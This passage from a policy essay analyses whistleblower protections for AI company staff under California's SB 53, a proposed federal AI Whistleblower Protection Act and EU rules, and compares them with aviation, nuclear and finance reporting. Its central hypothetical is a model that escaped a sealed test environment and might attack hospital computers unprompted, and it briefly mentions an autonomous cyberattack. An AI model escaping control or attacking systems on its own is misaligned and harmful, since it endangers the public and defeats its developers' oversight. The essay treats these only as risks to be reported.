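| Aviation | Anyone, to NASA. The NTSB investigates accidents | Anonymity, and a waiver of penalties for honest mistakes | Anonymous near misses, and full reports on crashes | NASA removes identifying details. The NTSB can publish a secret if safety requires it |
| Nuclear power | Anyone, to the NRC | A ban on retaliation and on contracts that discourage reports | The number of allegations at each reactor site, and enforcement actions | The NRC reads them and can withhold them |
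| Finance | Anyone with original information, to the SEC | 10% to 30% of the penalties collected | The case against the company, but seldom the source | Mostly confidential unless the SEC needs them in a case |
| Software | Outside researchers, to the company | Credit, sometimes a bounty, and often a promise not to sue | The flaw, after a fix or a deadline | The researcher works from the product and needs no internal records |
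| AI | Staff to managers, officials or reporters, and outside testers to the company | Some state laws and companies' own promises | Whatever companies publish, critics find and evaluators may print | The company usually decides |

Several of the most useful features of these reporting systems depend on an agency with powers that nobody has over AI developers. The FAA's waiver is valuable only because the FAA can suspend a pilot's licence. AI engineers have no licence to lose. They fear being fired or sued, and only their employer can promise not to do either.

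The SEC pays whistleblowers a share of the penalties it collects, so large awards depend on large penalties. If California's attorney general won $5 million from a developer under the state's AI safety law and gave an informant 30%, the informant would receive $1.5 million, a little less than the equity Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit papers. Inspections also differ, since METR enters an AI company only by invitation, whereas managers at the Saint Lucie nuclear plant could not turn away the NRC's inspectors.

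American whistleblower law is also divided by subject, as regulation is. The lawyer Stephen Kohn told TechTarget for its June 2024 article *Catastrophic AI risks highlight need for whistleblower laws* that there are about 60 federal whistleblower laws, each covering a subject such as meat safety, airlines or tax. Geoffrey Rapp, a law professor at the University of Toledo, said that an employee of an AI company would have little federal protection unless she could bring her concern under one of them, for instance by showing that the company had lied to investors.

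AI companies could adopt other features without a regulator. They could adopt the whole safe harbour now, agree to fixed deadlines for answering outside testers, and drop contract terms that discourage staff from reporting. They could also support a reporting system like NASA's, which would collect near misses from every developer and publish them without names. A federal agency that doesn't regulate AI companies would be a better host than a nonprofit, because the immunity in trade-secret law covers confidential reports to officials and lawyers.

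The software deadline is harder to apply to insiders. A researcher who finds a flaw by testing a product has no duty to the company to keep it secret, so she can threaten to publish. An employee who learns from an internal memo that her company has skipped a safety check does have a duty of secrecy, and waiting 90 days does not free her to publish the memo.

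## Laws to protect people who report on AI companies

Employees with a duty of confidentiality depend on the law to protect them when they disclose what they know about their company. California and the European Union have included such protection in their AI rules, and Congress has been considering a federal version since 2025. All three measures have the most difficulty protecting employees who report dangers that aren't illegal.

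Suppose an engineer in San Francisco works on a large developer's next model. In her tests the model escaped a sealed environment, and she believes it could attack hospital computers without being told to. Her colleagues think she is exaggerating, and the company has broken no law. She could warn a senior manager, a government body, a safety nonprofit such as METR, or a journalist, and she wants to know which she can tell without losing her job.

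Older American laws give little help to an employee who reports on an AI company. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report securities fraud or breaches of the SEC's rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. It would help her only if her employer was listed and she thought it had misled investors about a model. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code covers employees in every industry, but only when they report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains.

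California courts also let people sue over dismissals that violate public policy. Luskin (2025) argues in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that this gives AI employees significant rights. But the courts normally require the policy to be based on a statute or constitutional provision, and the engineer would struggle to name one when the danger breaks no law.

### California's SB 53

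Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), her protection depends on her job and on the size of the danger.

The law protects warnings about lawful dangers only when they come from an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". It is not yet clear how many people this covers. LawAI notes that the theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident, so a broad reading would cover everyone who works on information security, while a narrow one would cover only the few people assigned to catastrophic risks. The engineer builds models, so the narrow reading could exclude her even though she ran the tests. Contractors get no protection on either reading, although AI companies often hire them to look for dangerous behaviour in models.

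If she qualifies, she must have "reasonable cause to believe" that what the company is doing creates a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, and the danger must come from a catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

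- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user.

The list includes an unprompted attack on hospitals. In LawAI's reading, the attack would not count if the engineer expected a criminal to direct it, however many patients died. A danger to 49 people would not count either, and hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents might not. In New York, a danger of significant harm to one person can be enough.

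Luskin calls the burdens on employees "near impossible". That is too strong, because the engineer only has to prove she had good reason to believe a catastrophe might happen, not that it would. But she has to decide whether to speak before any judge has ruled on her reasons, and nobody can calculate how many people an unprecedented attack would kill.

The July attack on Hugging Face shows how much the threshold excludes. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, imagine an OpenAI employee who saw the risk beforehand and reported it to a government body. The autonomous cyberattack was serious, but nothing public suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion, so the employee would have had to argue that it could have been far worse.

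A protected warning can go to the attorney general, a "federal authority", a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. LawAI and Luskin doubt that a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. Nonprofits and journalists are not on the list.

The engineer has one way around the threshold. SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own safety framework or to mislead the public about following it, and section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a violation of law. If her company's framework promises not to release a model that escapes its test environment, a plan to release this one may give her a violation to report, regardless of her job or how small the harm is. She should therefore read the framework before she talks to anyone. A company that keeps its promises vague to avoid fines also reduces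 what its staff can safely report, perhaps unintentionally.

SB 53's rules on proof are more favorable to the engineer. Once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can also ask a court to halt the retaliation while the case continues, and the judge must consider whether refusing would frighten her colleagues. The fine for retaliation is small, however. LawAI puts the maximum at $10,000 per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the point at which SB 53 treats a developer as large, takes in about every ten minutes. The maximum for breaking the law's other rules is $1 million.

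### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a 2025 bill from U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their jobs. They could report violations of federal law, security lapses that could let somebody steal advanced AI, and a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths. LawAI considers the protection for warnings about dangers that break no law the bill's most important feature, because California's general whistleblower law lacks it.

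Federal employees have long had protection for reporting a "substantial and specific danger", so judges have some experience interpreting the phrase. The best-known case concerned Teresa Chambers, who was dismissed as chief of the US Park Police after she told *The Washington Post* that her force was understaffed. A federal appeals court said judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might come and how serious it would be. Chambers got her job back in 2011.

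A general fear that AI will one day kill everyone would probably fail that test. The engineer has a reasonable chance of passing it because she has a named model, a test result and a release date.

The word "failure" is the difficulty, because the engineer would have to show both that the danger was real enough and that the company had responded badly to it. The company could point to any response, such as a meeting or an extra test, as evidence that it had acted appropriately. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), a paper from two groups that want a stronger version of the bill to pass, says that no other federal whistleblower law contains such a condition.

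The bill's wording may also protect an employee's second complaint better than her first, which is the one a sensible company most wants to hear. When she first tells her manager about the danger, nobody has had a chance to respond, so arguably nobody has failed to do so. Congress could solve both problems by deleting the condition, as Gitau and colleagues recommend.

The bill would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement, any member of Congress, the whistleblower's supervisors, and other colleagues with the authority to deal with the problem. Like California's law, it would not protect reports to nonprofits or journalists.

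The bill also protects only a "lawful act" of reporting. The immunity in federal trade-secret law would not help an employee who suspects no violation. If she described a model's design to a senator, her employer might argue that she had misused a trade secret and that the bill did not protect her. She would be safer describing what the model did and leaving out how it works.

If her employer dismissed her anyway, she could win back her old job, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. If she earned $300,000 a year and won after two years out of work, her double back pay would be $1.2 million. Whether she would also recover unvested shares is less certain, according to Gitau and colleagues, and for senior AI staff those may be worth more than the salary. The bill would also void any contract term, including an arbitration clause, that waived these rights.

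The bill sets limits of up to six years for going to court, but a whistleblower would first have to complain to the Department of Labor under the procedure for airline workers, which has a 90-day deadline. If she missed that deadline, a court could decide that she had lost her claim.

In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Sayidali and colleagues describe its protections as nearly identical to those in Grassley's bill, so it would probably protect the engineer in the same cases. They say the amendment strengthens Grassley's bill by covering contractors, but that bill already covers them.

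### The European rules

What the engineer fears may be illegal in the EU, whose AI Act requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". A company that ignored a well-founded warning about hospitals could be breaking that rule. Lawyers might still dispute how far the duty applies to a model that the company has not yet put on the European market.

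The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 sets minimum standards that each member country writes into national law, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It covers unlawful conduct and acts that "defeat the object or the purpose" of the rules. It protects people who turn out to be mistaken, as long as they had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true. Protection extends beyond employees to contractors, job applicants and shareholders, and to colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation. LawAI points out that SB 53, by contrast, does not cover relatives, although many couples in the San Francisco area both work in AI.

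The directive also protects some people who go to the press. The engineer would qualify if she had reported to the authorities and they had taken no appropriate action in time. She could go directly to a journalist if she had reasonable grounds to think there was an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", that the authorities would probably do nothing, or that reporting to them would expose her to retaliation. If she qualified and needed to reveal a trade secret to expose the breach, the company could not hold her liable for revealing it.

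The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose models, opened an online channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. People can report anonymously, and the office can send them questions through the channel. Bommasani and colleagues note that the AI Act also gives people the right to complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether products follow the rules.

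The engineer could write to the AI Office from San Francisco, but the directive works through national laws, and a French or Irish court could hardly stop a Californian company from dismissing her at home. Google DeepMind's London staff are also outside the EU and rely on British law, including section 43J.

### Whom she can safely tell

The table assumes that the engineer's belief is reasonable and that her employer wants to dismiss her. The EU row assumes she works in a member country.

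| Rules | Key words | Senior manager | Government body | Safety nonprofit | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, if dealing with such risks is not part of her job (section 1102.5) | A "violation" of law | No | No | No | No |
| California, if it is (SB 53) | "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", from a catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes, the attorney general or a "federal authority" | No | No |
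| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" | Yes, though perhaps not the first time | Yes, including any member of Congress | No | No |
| Defence-bill amendment (proposed) | "substantial and specific" danger | Probably as above | Probably as above | Probably not | Probably not |
| EU directive and AI Act | Unlawful acts, or acts that "defeat the object or the purpose" of the rules | Yes, if she suspects a breach of the AI Act | Yes, on the same condition, including the AI Office | Not for a private conversation | Sometimes |

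The gap in the nonprofit column matters because AI companies' staff already talk to nonprofits. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, their dealings with METR and Redwood Research were part of the dispute. None of the American texts would clearly protect such conversations. Mikita Balesni says he also spoke with a board member and a senior executive. Under the federal bill, those talks could count as a protected report if he had warned them of a specific danger, and OpenAI might then have had to prove its reasons for dismissing him.

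Even with a "yes" in the government column, the engineer could keep her job and the company could still release the model, because officials may not have the power to stop it. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to act when nobody has broken the law, and that the state's Office of Emergency Services, which collects developers' incident reports, has no clear power to order a company to change anything. No federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks.

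### Where the federal bills stand

Grassley introduced his bill on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, introduced the House version. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a Senate shortcut that works only if no senator objects. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

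Congress had not finished the defence bill by 1 December. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a push from both parties to add limits on chip exports to the bill. A whistleblower amendment has to compete with such demands for a place in the bill, but it still has a better chance of passing there than as a separate bill, because Congress passes a defence bill every year. Defence bills are also hard for a president to block. Donald Trump vetoed one in 2020, and Congress overrode him.

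Any bill that has not passed lapses when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. Grassley will lose the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, but Coons will be in the majority. Senator Coons's office (2025) says he supports the bill because technology companies know much more about the dangers of their products than regulators and the public do. The bill already has supporters in both parties, so it looks more likely than most AI legislation to get the 60 votes that most Senate bills need.

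Congress could also cancel California's whistleblower protections by passing a broad national AI law, because SB 53 gives way to any federal law that overrides it. Anthropic said that its draft bill would leave states free to protect whistleblowers. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft, includes whistleblower protections, but Sayidali and colleagues praise them less warmly than Grassley's.

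### How broad the protection should be

In a 2025 report for California's governor that preceded SB 53, Bommasani and colleagues described the choices a legislature has to make about who gets whistleblower protection, what people may report and whom they may tell, but did not recommend a particular law. They found that many existing laws concentrate on illegal conduct, and gave the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy, which might be dangerous but legal. SB 53 made such releases illegal for large developers.

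They wrote that protecting contractors and others strengthens accountability but costs more, because companies may need new reporting channels and legal arrangements. California chose the narrower, cheaper coverage. It also limited the law to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only two such companies from public information, OpenAI and xAI, though the number has probably grown since.

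Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to cover anyone whom a developer has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement. Otherwise, a METR researcher who found that a developer had misreported its test results would have no protection against the developer, because it does not pay her. The case for protecting her is strong, but a remedy is hard to design. A court can order a company to take back an employee, but ordering it to readmit an evaluator whose agreement has run out is a bigger step, and companies that feared such lawsuits might admit fewer evaluators.

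The federal bill also applies to almost any American employer and to any violation of federal law related to the use of AI, with an exception for common products such as word processors. A bank clerk who reported that a lending algorithm discriminated illegally could qualify for protection. Supporters see this breadth as an advantage, but it also means thousands of businesses far from the AI industry could face claims.

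Some of those claims would be weak. An engineer who expects a bad performance review might send her manager a memo about safety the day before. If the company dismissed her a month later, it would have to show that the memo did not cause the decision, perhaps by handing over years of personnel records. Gitau and colleagues would go further and have courts presume retaliation whenever a company punished someone within 90 days of a report, unless the company proved otherwise. I think this would tempt some people to file reports as protection against dismissal. Requiring the person's belief to be reasonable would stop the least plausible claims, but usually only after the company had paid legal fees.

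None of the American texts protects a leak to the press, so the objection about leaks is weaker than it sounds. It has more force against the federal bill, because an employee could go to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, and the Constitution protects a member who reads a company's secret aloud in a debate. California was more careful, exempting whistleblowers' reports from public-records requests and telling the attorney general to "strongly consider" trade secrets and security before passing the reports on.

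Gitau and colleagues also propose protecting public disclosure when other reporting has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. This is close to the European rule. A company's best argument against it is that publishing a secret can't be undone if the employee turns out to be wrong. The best argument for it is that publicity may be the only thing that could stop a dangerous but lawful release while nobody in government has the power to do so. I would accept the proposal if it protected descriptions of the danger but not of the design.

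Other gaps in the federal bill would be easier to close. It does not protect people who report breaches of state AI laws, although states have passed most of the existing AI laws. Gitau and colleagues also note that it does not stop employers from punishing foreign workers through their visas. They suggest fining companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation, or up to $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue.

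Khalid (2026) reports in *California's hi-tech whistleblower law falling short* that internet freedom advocates consider the state's law, SB 53, too watered down to protect whistleblowers effectively. Their criticism seems fair for warnings about dangers that break no law, but they overlook SB 53's largest effect. Any employee of a large developer can now report a broken safety promise to the state with legal protection.

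### Reporting inside the company

Under SB 53, a large developer must also give covered employees a "reasonable" way to raise concerns anonymously within the company. It must send the person who made the report a monthly update on its investigation and response, and share reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. It need not share a report with an officer or director who is accused in it.

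This is probably the most useful part of the law for the engineer, if it covers her. Her colleagues think she is exaggerating, and without the quarterly report the directors might never hear about the argument. A company of that size would spend little on sending yearly notices, maintaining a form and paying staff to write the updates. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) describes the notices as going to all employees. The law requires them only for covered employees, but telling everyone is sensible while nobody knows who is covered.

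The law does not specify who should run the reporting process, and LawAI worries that a company could assign it to in-house lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or to an executive whom someone might want to report. The law also does not forbid a company from working out who sent an anonymous report, which may be easy if only a dozen people ran the tests.

An employee who writes in good faith can use the process, but the protection against retaliation requires "reasonable cause to believe", which is a stricter test. So if the company discovered the engineer's name and retaliated, she could lose her case because a judge found her fears sincere but unreasonable, even though she had used the process properly. California could fix this by using the good-faith test for both.

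There is little public evidence about how well these channels work. OpenAI and Anthropic have published their whistleblowing policies, so outsiders can see what staff may report and to whom, but not whether staff trust the process or whether a report has ever delayed a release. The cases that became public, such as Andreas Kirsch's at Google DeepMind, are discouraging. But they are a biased sample, because an employee whose company fixed the problem has little reason to go public.

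A developer could publish each year how many reports it received, how many it upheld and how long it took to answer them, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for the allegations it receives. SB 53 does not require this. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual summary of the reports that covered employees make to the state, with identifying details and trade secrets removed, but the summary will not cover reports made only within a company.
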